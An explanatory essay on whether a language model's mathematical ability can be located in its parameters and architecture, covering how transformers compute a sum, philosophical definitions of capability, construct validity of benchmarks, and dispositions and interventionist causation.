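# Can a Language Model's Mathematical Ability Be Traced to Its Parameters and Architecture?

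## How parameters and architecture produce an answer

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Its makers choose its design but do not program it to add or to prove theorems. The design, or architecture, determines which operations the program applies to the text and to its parameters, and in what order. The parameters, or weights, are numbers (billions of them in the larger models) that start out random. An automatic training procedure adjusts them until the program predicts a huge collection of writing well. Further training turns the result into an assistant that answers questions.

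Language models do arithmetic, solve school word problems and, as of 2026, settle famous open questions in mathematics. A trained model consists of its parameters and its architecture, so the ability must in some sense be in them. It is much less clear whether anyone can say where it is or what form it takes. A first step is to trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, and the prompt "36 + 59 =" is short enough to trace in full.

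### From a prompt to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a family of architectures that dates from 2017. A separate program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose it splits "36+59=" into "36", "+", "59" and "=". (Some models split numbers into single digits, in which case the answer takes two rounds, "9" and then "5".) At this point the model receives only the identities of the four vocabulary entries, with nothing to mark "36" as a quantity or as smaller than "59".

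Each vocabulary entry has its own row in a large table of parameters. The row is a vector, or list of numbers, that researchers call the token's embedding. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is of a common and fairly small type, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. In such a model, "36" starts out as the same 4,096 numbers whether it is in a sum or a street address, and the layers then do all the processing that makes it part of this particular sum.

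Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave what is now the usual picture of the layers. The model keeps a vector at each of the four positions, and every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. They named this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own. The layers add to it through two kinds of component, attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs).

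Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Take a head at work on "=". It multiplies the vector there by one parameter matrix to get a "query", multiplies the vector at every position up to and including "=" by another matrix to get "keys", and scores each position by the dot product of its key with the query. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Say the weights come out as 0.48 for "36", 0.48 for "59" and 0.02 each for "+" and "=". The head passes each position's vector through a third matrix, averages the results using those weights, passes the average through a fourth, and adds what comes out to the stream at "=". If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head adds

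$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$. Each layer runs many heads side by side, and each head has its own matrices, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out. A single head moves only a narrow slice of the vector, often 64 or 128 numbers' worth.

Because $j \le i$, heads draw only on the current position and earlier ones, so the vector at "36" never contains anything about 59. The model can therefore combine the two numbers only at "59" or "=", and only heads at "=" can draw on the whole prompt.

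MLPs, by contrast, work on one position at a time. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) writes the step as $h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(h)$, where $h$ is the vector at that position. The MLP multiplies $h$ by a matrix to get a value for each of its neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each value (ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a vector the same size as $h$. Once the heads have brought information about 36 and 59 to the same position, an MLP can compute a function of both.

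Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, which maps the embedding directly to the output. It can use only the current token, so it can at best reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Given either "36 + 59 =" or "2 + 2 =", it would produce whatever most often follows an equals sign.

After the last layer, one more parameter matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at "=" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities, as *VISIT* (2023) describes for models of the GPT-2 type. Softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total. In an invented example where "95" scores 6, "85" scores 3 and "96" scores 2, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The software that runs the model then picks either the likeliest token or one drawn at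 random according to the probabilities. Most systems also have a setting, the temperature, that divides the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 2, the same three scores give 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%, so if the software draws at random, the model gets the sum wrong about one time in four, even though its parameters haven't changed.

The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The answer "95" takes only one or two rounds, while a written solution may take thousands. The parameters stay the same throughout, but the input to each round includes all the text generated so far.

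This describes how information can move through a transformer to produce a sum, but not what the heads and MLPs of a given model compute to reach "95". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found two pathways in Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit.

### Parameters, architecture and activations

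The intermediate numbers in this computation (the vectors in the stream, the attention weights and the neuron values) are activations, which change with each input. In a large model, they are easy to confuse with the parameters because both are long lists of numbers. A toy network makes the difference clear.

Adding 36 and 59 on paper means carrying a 1, because 6 + 9 is more than 9. An MLP with two neurons can detect the carry. Feed it the two last digits, $a$ and $b$, and let it compute

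$$\text{ReLU}(a + b - 9) - \text{ReLU}(a + b - 10).$$

The output is 1 when the digits sum to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. The network has eight parameters: four input weights, all equal to 1; the constants −9 and −10; and the output weights 1 and −1. The architecture is the instruction to form two weighted sums, apply ReLU to each, and combine the results. The activations are the two neurons' outputs.

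| What changes | Digits | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting case) | 6 and 9 | 6, 5 | 1 |
| The input | 3 and 5 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| The input and two parameters (−7 and −8 for −9 and −10) | 3 and 5 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| The input and the architecture (no ReLU) | 3 and 5 | −1, −2 | 1 |

The same architecture detects carries in base eight, where 3 + 5 does carry, if −7 and −8 replace the old constants. Without ReLU, the formula becomes $(a+b-9)-(a+b-10)$, which is 1 for every pair of digits, so the original eight parameters no longer detect carries. The carry detector needs both the right parameters and the right operations, and it makes little sense to ask which of them is responsible for its ability without saying what is held fixed.

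Real models differ from this in scale. According to Elhage and colleagues, a typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At a width of 4,096, one layer has 16,384 neuron activations for each token and two matrices of about 67 million parameters each.

### What the whole model explains

Every correct mathematical answer a language model gives is produced by its architecture $F$ and parameters $\theta$, together with the prompt $x$ and the sampling choices $r$, which include any random draws. We can write the output as $F_\theta(x, r)$. If all four are fixed, the output is fixed too, apart from small rounding differences between computers.

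Saying that a model's parameters and architecture produced its answer to 36 + 59 is true whether the answer is 95 or 85, and it is equally true of any text the model writes. It therefore gives no reason to expect that a model which can add 36 and 59 can also add 47 and 18. A complete record of the activations for one prompt accounts for that prompt in full detail, but it doesn't show what the model will do with the next one either.

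A useful answer must be smaller or more abstract than the whole model, and it must hold across many problems. A smaller answer might be a few attention heads, or a small share of the parameters, that the model relies on for sums and little else. A more abstract answer might be a procedure, such as "outputs 1 when the digits sum to ten or more" for the toy network. This procedure is shorter than the list of parameters and operations, covers all hundred pairs of digits, and explains why the base-eight version gets 3 + 5 wrong when used for ordinary sums. Experiments are needed to show whether such an account is true of a real model and describes what causes its answers.

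Another advantage of the abstract kind is that it can describe what models with different parameters have in common. If we double the toy network's input weights and constants and halve its output weights, it still computes exactly the same function. Transformers allow such changes on a much larger scale. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two models could therefore have exactly the same ability even if almost none of their parameters matched, so a list of particular parameter values can't be what they have in common.

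A model's mathematical ability may have no useful explanation in terms of its parameters and architecture. A model could in principle store a separate association for each of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and then no explanation of its success would be much shorter than the list of sums. It could also use a procedure so spread out and so entangled with everything else the model does that no single part is responsible for addition. Both possibilities need to be tested, and the results may differ from one mathematical task to another.

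### Several things called mathematical ability

The phrase "mathematical ability" covers different skills, including recall and calculation. Recalling that 6 + 9 is 15 requires only a stored fact, and Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. But there are $10^{20}$ ordered pairs of numbers of up to ten digits, and training text contains at most a tiny fraction of their sums. A model that adds such numbers reliably must therefore use a more general method than lookup.

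In a word problem, a model must work out what to calculate before it can do the calculation. If a theatre sells 36 tickets on Friday and 59 on Saturday, and the question is how many it sold in all, the model must first recognise that it should add 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues make this point about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which reuses parts of its addition machinery in settings as different as tables of astronomical measurements. They leave to future work how the model determines that it should add, and which numbers to use. A model can fail at this step even when its arithmetic is sound, and its answer will look just as wrong as if it had added incorrectly.

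Proving a theorem is even less like adding two numbers. The output is a long argument in which every step must hold, and the model may run many thousands of times to produce it. "The model proved it" can also refer to several jobs. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, an internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof line by line. Neurons that store 6 + 9 = 15 may play no part in finding the arguments, so evidence about what causes one of these abilities is not yet evidence about the others.

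The gap between what models can do and what anyone has explained is widest here. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that its model Claude wrote in 11 days (*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented results on hundreds of open problems, which took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Researchers have traced the mechanisms behind much simpler tasks, closer to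 "36 + 59 =". Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, and their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

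## What it means for a model to have a mathematical capability

Suppose a language model answers 95 of 100 addition problems correctly. That score describes its performance on one test. Saying that the model can add attributes a capability to it, which includes adding numbers that nobody has ever given it. Performance doesn't always reflect capability. A model may do badly because of an odd prompt even though it can add, or do well without being able to add because the test and its answers were in its training data. Before looking for the cause of a capability, researchers need to know which models have it, which requires defining what it means to have it.

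### Succeeding if it tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin draw on a long debate about human abilities. One view, which goes back to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, is that a person can do something when she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this view to say that a model can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the same definition.

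Harding and Sharadin count only the parameters and the architecture as the model. They treat the prompt, the division of text into tokens and the temperature as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone takes an eye test. The task needs a set of problems and a standard of success. In two-digit addition, a problem is a pair of numbers $(x, y)$, and the model succeeds if it outputs $x + y$. On their account, the model can do X if there are some background conditions under which, reliably across the problems, it does X successfully whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

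"Trying" is shorthand for the clause about explanation, and it doesn't imply that a model has a will. Harding and Sharadin judge an explanation by its predictions. If a model outputs 57 because it is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change the output, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead of "23 + 34" should not. Their behavioural test for trying requires the output to change when the problem changes and to stay the same when only the wording does. The output need not be correct, so a model can try to add and fail.

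Two of their examples show why the clause is there. In one, the user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. In the other, the user tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question, then asks for the same sum, and the model happens to output 57. Both answers are right, but neither is evidence that the model can add. A model following the fixed instruction will still output 57 when 24 replaces 23, and a model picking at random may well output something else when "plus" replaces the plus sign.

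Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners use a simpler definition without that clause, under which a model can do X if it reliably does X in some background conditions. Their counterexample is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have memorised the label of every vase, or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones when the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. In both cases he sorts reliably but can't detect forgeries. Their real example is BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and did worse when researchers wrote examples on which those shortcuts gave wrong answers.

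The clause also separates changes in a score that come from how often the model attempts the task from those that come from how often its attempts succeed. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt help get the model to attempt the task, and that asking for written reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it does. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it attempt them less often and leaves the capability in place.

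### Four awkward cases

A model that stores all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and only looks them up would pass the behavioural test, because its output changes with the numbers but not with the wording. Harding and Sharadin would accept that this model can add these numbers, since they allow that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries.

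If we delete half of the table, the model no longer counts as able to add small numbers. It still gets full marks on any test that uses only the sums it has kept, but it fails on the rest, as we would expect if it recites stored sums but not if it adds. At most it has what Harding and Sharadin call a deployment-specific ability, one that holds in a setting where only stored sums come up. On their definition, a model that gets all sums of small numbers right can add small numbers, whether it uses lookup or a procedure. The method matters once the numbers are too long for the table.

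Their lucky guesser is an imaginary program named UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws every token at random from the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it gets a given one-token answer right about once in 100,000 attempts. A long run of right answers is extremely unlikely but possible, so no finite test score can rule out luck with certainty. Rephrasing the question soon exposes UNIFORM, because its output keeps changing when it should stay the same. Luck is more plausible on multiple-choice tests, where a model that picks at random among four options will get two questions in a row right about once in sixteen tries, and ten in a row about once in a million.

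A model may fail when the user simply asks for a sum but succeed after a few worked examples. The definition requires the conditional to hold only in some background conditions, so this model can add, and its failure on the bare question is a failure of performance. The definition is generous, but its clause about trying excludes a model that copies 57 out of its prompt, since that model isn't attempting addition. A prompt that spells out column addition step by step is harder to judge. The model's answers then depend on the numbers in the right way, so it counts as able to add, although someone could fairly object that the prompt supplied the method. Harding and Sharadin would, however, treat complicated surrounding software as part of a new model, and this plausibly applies when a model sends its sums to a calculator.

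The last case is a model that reaches right answers by an invalid method. For example, a model might add each column correctly but never carry a 1 from the units to the tens. It outputs 57 for 23 + 34, which is right, and 85 for 36 + 59, which is wrong. Of the 10,000 sums of numbers below 100, 5,500 need no carry from the units, so a careless choice of problems could easily give this model a perfect score. The two-part test doesn't expose the flaw at 23 + 34 either, because the model correctly outputs 58 when 24 replaces 23, and rewording the problem doesn't change its answer. Exposing the flaw takes a problem that requires a carry from the units, such as 28 + 34, where the model outputs 52 instead of 62. Harding and Sharadin make the general point that ruling out a rival explanation takes inputs for which it predicts a different output. To choose such inputs, the evaluator has to think of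 the rival explanation first.

Harding and Sharadin would have to grant the capability to a model whose invalid method gave the right answer to every problem, as they do for the complete table. That seems acceptable for sums. For proofs, checking only the conclusion would be a mistake, but the standard of success can also cover the steps, as it does when Lean checks a proof. Lean can also check a proof that nobody has written before. This helps in testing for original mathematical discovery, which Harding and Sharadin list among the capabilities that no benchmark fixed in advance is suited to test.

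The condition that a model would succeed if it tried still has a weakness. A model that never tries to add satisfies it trivially, because it has no failed attempts. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when attempts are few. They also consider a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. This model seems to have lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They offer a possible repair, which also requires that the model has some action open to it by which it would succeed. An action is open to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce the text in question.

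### Whether a capability has to be inside the model

Kevin keeps his ability when the lights go out. Harding and Sharadin locate it "in his head", and they treat a model's capability as equally stable across prompts. But their definition refers only to outputs and what best explains them, so the complete table satisfies it as well as any procedure for adding would.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts two ways of making the idea precise. On one, a model $f$ has a capability $g$ over a set of inputs $A$ when

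$$f|_A \approx g,$$

which means that the model's outputs approximately match those of $g$ on the inputs in $A$. Only behaviour matters here. On the other, a model has a capability for addition if it contains any circuit (a subset of its components and their connections) that can add, even if the neurons in that circuit are never active. The two conceptions give opposite answers for a model that contains a working adder with no influence on its output. Harding and Sharadin's definition gives a third answer, that it depends on whether some prompt would bring the adder into use.

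Harding and Sharadin don't claim that behavioural tests can always identify a model's capabilities. If two capabilities would produce the same outputs in all conditions, no behavioural test can distinguish them. Even when the outputs differ, some doubt remains about which explanation is best. In such cases, they write, it may be necessary to look inside the model and intervene on its representations. Some philosophers hold that explaining an action by its goal ultimately depends on an inner state of whoever acts. If they are right, whether a model is "trying" to add is a fact about the computation it performs. Harding and Sharadin don't take a position on this view. The distinction between a capability and the computation that produces it resembles the older one between a glass's fragility and the structure that makes it fragile.

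### What a test score measures

Psychologists met the same problem with people. Nobody can observe mathematical ability directly, so calling something a test of mathematical ability needs justification. Psychologists treat this as a question of construct validity, where a construct is the unobserved attribute that the test is supposed to measure. They have at least three accounts of what construct validity requires.

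Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argue that we say what a construct is by stating the laws in which it occurs. These laws form a "nomological network" that links constructs to one another and, at some points, to observable things. Their example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits a theory of anxiety and counts against the idea that the test measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend observing how people arrive at their answers. If students often misread the questions on a test of mathematical competence, a low score does not show that their mathematics is poor.

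The testing theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane shifted attention from the construct a test is meant to measure to the conclusions people draw from its scores. Kane's method is to write out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the answers to a conclusion, then check whether they are complete and plausible. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That score may justify concluding that the system can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, but not that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, which requires a much larger inference. Asking whether the test is valid is therefore of little use without specifying the conclusion it is meant to support.

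In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a simpler and stronger criterion, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They argue that correlations with other attributes do not make a test valid, and that researchers should study the processes by which the attribute affects the score. If larger language models are better at both addition and French spelling, for example, a spelling test will correlate with the ability to add without measuring it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that existing estimates of capabilities from benchmark scores often act as proxies for model size.

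If the earlier model that kept half of its table were tested only on sums it had kept, Cronbach and Meehl would notice that its score doesn't agree with its scores on other addition tests. Kane would question the inference from the tested sums to the untested ones. Borsboom and colleagues would object that differences in stored answers produced the score, regardless of what it correlated with.

The causal claim that Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden make in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* is about differences between test-takers, which makes it weaker and less informative than it first appears. They argue that a cause of differences between people need not operate inside any one person. To draw conclusions about individuals, a researcher has to represent the processes in individuals. By the same reasoning, benchmark scores for a hundred models could reveal a real cause of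 the differences among them without revealing how any single model gets its answers.

### Freiesleben's case against the causal account

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers who test language models should follow Cronbach and Meehl. He thinks Messick and Kane's approach gives too little help in working out what a construct such as reasoning is. That complaint may be overstated, since *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which Freiesleben wrote with Sebastian Zezulka, notes that an argument about test scores can incorporate a theory of the construct, including a causal one. He proposes starting with an established theory of human cognitive abilities and checking whether models' scores fit it. The scores may fit poorly, because some studies suggest that a model can score very high on reasoning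 and very low on working memory, which the human theory links. The data alone don't show whether to change the test or the theory.

He argues against Borsboom's account by elimination. He says the account makes a demand that nobody has met for language models, and that the ways of avoiding this demand fail. A realist about capabilities who defends the account has a reply to each step.

Freiesleben starts from the requirement that a benchmark measures reasoning only if reasoning exists and causes the variation in scores. The realist agrees, but can add that reasoning can exist without being located in one identifiable part of the model. A capability could be an abstract procedure shared by models with quite different parameters, like the rule for carrying in the toy network. This step of the argument concerns what the theory requires, so experiments can't provide evidence for or against it.

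He then argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than produce behaviour that resembles human reasoning. Anyone who infers an inner attribute from behaviour needs especially strong evidence, so he puts the burden of proof on the realist. The theorems that models proved in 2026 don't meet that burden, because a proof is also behaviour. The realist's best answer is to start with a simple capability such as carrying. We know exactly what it means for a model to possess it, because we can point to the operations and constants that do the carrying and change the answers by changing them. Nobody has given a comparably exact description of "mathematical reasoning", and experiments can't fill that gap in theory by themselves. The burden of proof is still lighter for models than for people, because researchers with access to a model can read and alter all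 of its activations.

Freiesleben considers whether research on the insides of models could supply the missing evidence, and replies that its successes are fragmentary. Researchers have found mechanisms for narrow things, namely facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, and mathematical operations such as addition. He accepts that these findings partly support realism, but wants robust links between inner structure and complex capabilities before accepting more. *Foundational Challenges* is more optimistic about the narrow cases and describes the evidence from circuits as conclusive.

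Freiesleben's list includes addition, which gives some support to the realist about mathematical capabilities. The realist can also argue that failing to find a mechanism means little if the tools would have missed it, and Lindsey and colleagues' method fell short on most prompts. This premise depends more directly on evidence than Freiesleben's others. It would fail if researchers found one mechanism behind success on many kinds of mathematical problem, and it would become considerably stronger if researchers with much better tools kept finding separate tricks for separate problems.

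A realist might instead accept that benchmarks measure nothing in models, and stop attributing capabilities to them. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because talking about capabilities helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do, whether or not anything inside the models corresponds to those capabilities. But a realist can keep talking about capabilities and give up only the claim to have measured them. Harding and Sharadin's definition already gives "this model can add" a meaning that doesn't depend on finding a mechanism, and a score can predict later scores without measuring an attribute. The disagreement is about the word "measure", and discoveries about models are unlikely to settle it.

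That leaves a weaker realism, on which a capability is the corresponding behaviour. Freiesleben answers that a model's behaviour on one kind of task doesn't cause its behaviour on another. Without an inner attribute as the cause, only statistical relations are left, and the weaker realist's account is then the same as Cronbach and Meehl's. He seems to be right about behaviour. But two behaviours that don't cause each other may still have a common cause, and whether they do is a question for experiment. Freiesleben accepts that correlations can't prove a common cause, but he values them because a common cause should produce correlations, so their absence would be evidence against one.

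Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same addition machinery for plain sums and astronomical tables, and these shared parts are a candidate for the common cause of its performance on both. An experimenter could disable them and see whether the model gets worse at both tasks while its spelling stays the same. If it got worse at only one, those parts would not be the common cause, and any correlation between the two scores across models would need another explanation, perhaps model size.

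## What a causal basis is and how one could be shown

A glass vase falls off a desk and breaks. We could explain this by saying that it fell and was fragile, or that it fell and had an irregular atomic structure. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property we describe by what an object would do in certain circumstances. A vase can be fragile without ever breaking. Its atomic structure is the causal basis of its fragility, the property that, together with the fall, causes the vase to break.

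Harding and Sharadin's definition makes a capability a kind of disposition too. A model that can add would succeed if it tried, and it keeps this ability while it is writing French or stored unused on a disk. Asking what in the model underlies its ability to add is like asking what in the vase underlies its fragility, a question philosophers have debated for decades.

### Three claims about dispositions

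In *Three Theses about Dispositions* (1982), Prior, Pargetter and Jackson claim that every disposition has a causal basis, is distinct from that basis, and itself causes nothing. They define a causal basis as the property or complex of properties that, combined with the characteristic stimulus, is causally sufficient for the characteristic result. For the vase, the stimulus is a knock and the result is breaking.

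Their argument for the first claim assumes determinism. If a glass is fragile, a knock would break it, so something must be causally sufficient for the breaking. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions objects that this something need not be a property of the glass. It describes a gold chalice that an angel would shatter if anyone dropped it, where the cause lies in the angel. Similarly, when a prompt contains the answer, the cause of a language model's correct answer lies partly in the prompt. If the prompt contains only the problem, and the software always picks the most likely token, then the rest of the explanation must lie in the parameters and architecture. The argument therefore works better for models than for glasses, but it guarantees only that the whole model is a causal basis.

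The second claim rests partly on multiple realisation, the fact that one disposition can have different bases in different objects. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between molecules. If fragility were identical with both, the two would be identical with each other, which they aren't. In the same way, one model might add small numbers by looking up stored sums and another by carrying, so the ability to add can't be the same thing as either method. David Armstrong held instead that a disposition is its basis under another description. Stephen Mumford takes a middle position, that a particular vase's fragility is its structure but fragility in general isn't any one structure. An experimenter studying a single model would do the same experiments whichever view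 is correct.

The third claim follows from the other two if an event can have only one sufficient cause. The atomic structure is enough to explain the breaking, so the fragility would not be a cause of it. Jonathan Schaffer replies that events routinely have several sufficient causes. When a large rock breaks a window, for example, either half of the rock would have been enough to break it. Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, thinks the fragility and the atomic structure are the same property, referred to in two ways.

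Whoever is right, "it answered 95 because it can add" explains little, like the claim in Molière's joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". But it does give some information. Kistler points out that a glass that lands on a mine will break whether or not it is fragile, so citing fragility as the reason a glass broke at least places the cause in the glass. Similarly, citing a model's ability to add rules out that it copied 95 from the prompt.

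The 1982 definition has one flaw that matters for models. A fragile cup wrapped in packing material keeps its atomic structure but survives a fall, so the structure isn't sufficient for breaking. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests instead that a property is the causal basis of a disposition if, whenever an object with that property is in the right conditions and produces the result, the property and the conditions together causally explain the result. A model told to output 57 whatever the question is like the wrapped cup. It may still contain everything it uses to add, and its wrong answers are no evidence that it doesn't.

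### Whether an ability needs an inner state

Gilbert Ryle would have said that none of this belongs in an account of what an ability is. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he says we can find out whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by luck or skill by seeing whether he can do it again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and whether he can advise the man next to him. Ryle describes this as an inquiry into capacities, "not into causes". Harding and Sharadin's test, which changes the numbers in a sum and then the wording, is the same kind of inquiry. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett compares such inquiry to banking, where a financial genius may know everything worth knowing about bank balances and nothing about how banks store them.

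Ryle also warned against expecting a single inner process behind a skill, because a skill can be exercised in indefinitely many ways. *A Defence of Dispositionalism* (Owens, 2014) defends a descendant of Ryle's view. It draws on Stephen Stich's idea that a mind could keep "two sets of books", one for speech and one for other behaviour. Something similar happens when surgeons disconnect a patient's brain hemispheres. The patient may draw an object that appeared on the left while denying that he saw anything. A language model could likewise use one mechanism for "36 + 59 =" and another for a word problem about theatre tickets, and still be able to add.

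Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, replies that Ryle confuses the meaning of a concept with the nature of the thing it applies to. The concept of a skill may refer only to what a person would do, while the skill itself also involves something going on inside the person. This seems right, and it allows Ryle to be correct about what the concept means. "This model can add" doesn't mean that the model contains an adder, but it may contain one, and finding out requires experiments on its internal workings.

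### Causes as difference-makers

Such experiments need an account of what causes are. The most useful one here is interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward developed. Roughly, $X$ is a cause of $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ while a stated background stays fixed. An intervention sets $X$ from outside and leaves the rest of the system's workings intact. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it as $do(X=x)$, so that $X$ causes $Y$ when

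$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) \neq P(Y \mid do(X=x'))$$

for some pair of values $x$ and $x'$. This differs from the ordinary conditional probability $P(Y \mid X=x)$, which tells us what to expect when we merely observe that $X$ has the value $x$.

To see the difference, suppose we add a third neuron to the carry detector. It computes $\text{ReLU}(a+b-9)$, as the first does, but has an output weight of 0. Both neurons are active exactly when the digits carry, so whenever we observe the third neuron at 0, the output is also 0. But if we set the third neuron to 0 ourselves, the output is still 1 for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits. If we set the first neuron to 0 instead, the output is never 1, so of these two neurons, only the first causes the output.

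In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman quotes Woodward's four conditions for an intervention that tests whether $X$ causes $Y$. The intervention must cause the change in $X$, override everything else that normally sets $X$, affect $Y$ only through $X$, and be independent of other causes of $Y$. Overwriting one activation in a running model can meet all four. Retraining a model until it stops carrying digits in addition usually fails the third condition, because training changes many parameters at once and any of them could be responsible for the new answers.

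Whether something makes a difference depends on background conditions. Mackie (1965) discusses a short-circuit that sets fire to a house. The short-circuit was part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the fire, including inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler. It was neither sufficient on its own nor necessary. An attention head that contributes to addition is similar, because it needs embeddings to read and later layers to use its output.

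The short-circuit was a trigger, an event that set off the fire, while the inflammable material was a standing condition. Ryle thought that a standing trait such as politeness can't cause someone to pass the salt at a particular moment, because only an event, such as hearing a request, can do that. Kistler follows John Stuart Mill in counting standing conditions as causes too, and points out that the current in a wire depends on the wire's unchanging resistance as well as on the voltage. In a language model, the prompt is the trigger and the parameters are standing causes. A different prompt explains why one model gives two different answers, and different parameters can explain why two models of the same design answer the same prompt differently. The causal basis of a model's ability to add is a standing cause, although experimenters often look for it by altering activations, which exist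 only while the model runs.

### Can anyone intervene on a function?

Buijsman thinks that, strictly speaking, causal language doesn't apply to machine learning systems. He argues that such a system is an abstract mathematical object, a function from inputs to outputs that is distinct from any computer that runs it. When people ask why a system gives an output, they want to understand this function, and nothing inside a function causes anything, just as nothing causes 2 + 2 to be 4.

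Buijsman doesn't reject the experiments. He holds that the output depends on the input and the internal values, in that the output would have been different if they had been different. He also holds that changes to the internal values can meet Woodward's conditions once we remove the word "cause" from those conditions. His difficulty is that the input explains the output and not the reverse, yet equations can be read in both directions, and software can work back from a desired output to the smallest change of input that would produce it. His solution is to appeal to the program's order of execution, in which earlier values determine later ones.

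This solution relies on the physical process that Buijsman wants to keep separate from the system. A running model is a sequence of events in computer chips, and he agrees that these events cause one another. An experimenter who sets an attention head's output to zero is intervening in the full sense, because this changes what is stored in a machine and a different answer appears on the screen. As long as the hardware and code work properly, the result also holds for the abstract function. Such experiments therefore support causal claims about running models and, on Buijsman's view, matching non-causal claims about functions.

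His view does fit some explanations better. Algebra explains why the carry detector fails without ReLU, so nobody has to run the network to find out.

### Choosing the level of description

An intervention can show that something inside the model makes a difference, but we still have to decide how to describe it. Stephen Yablo argues that a cause should be proportional to its effect, neither more specific nor more general than the effect requires. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. The object's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would also have pecked if it had been crimson.

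Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, quotes Woodward's version, in which one choice of cause is better than another to the extent that claims using it avoid "falsity" and "omission". Suppose the carry detector outputs 1 for the digits 6 and 9. Citing those two digits as the cause omits 7 and 8, which give the same output. Citing the presence of a digit above 4 falsely suggests that 5 and 0 also carry. Citing a sum of ten or more avoids both faults.

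Language models with different parameters can implement the same procedure, which is called multiple realisation. When such models all carry digits correctly in addition, the procedure is a more proportional explanation of what they have in common than any one model's parameter values. But someone who wants to repair a single model still needs to know which of its parameters to change.

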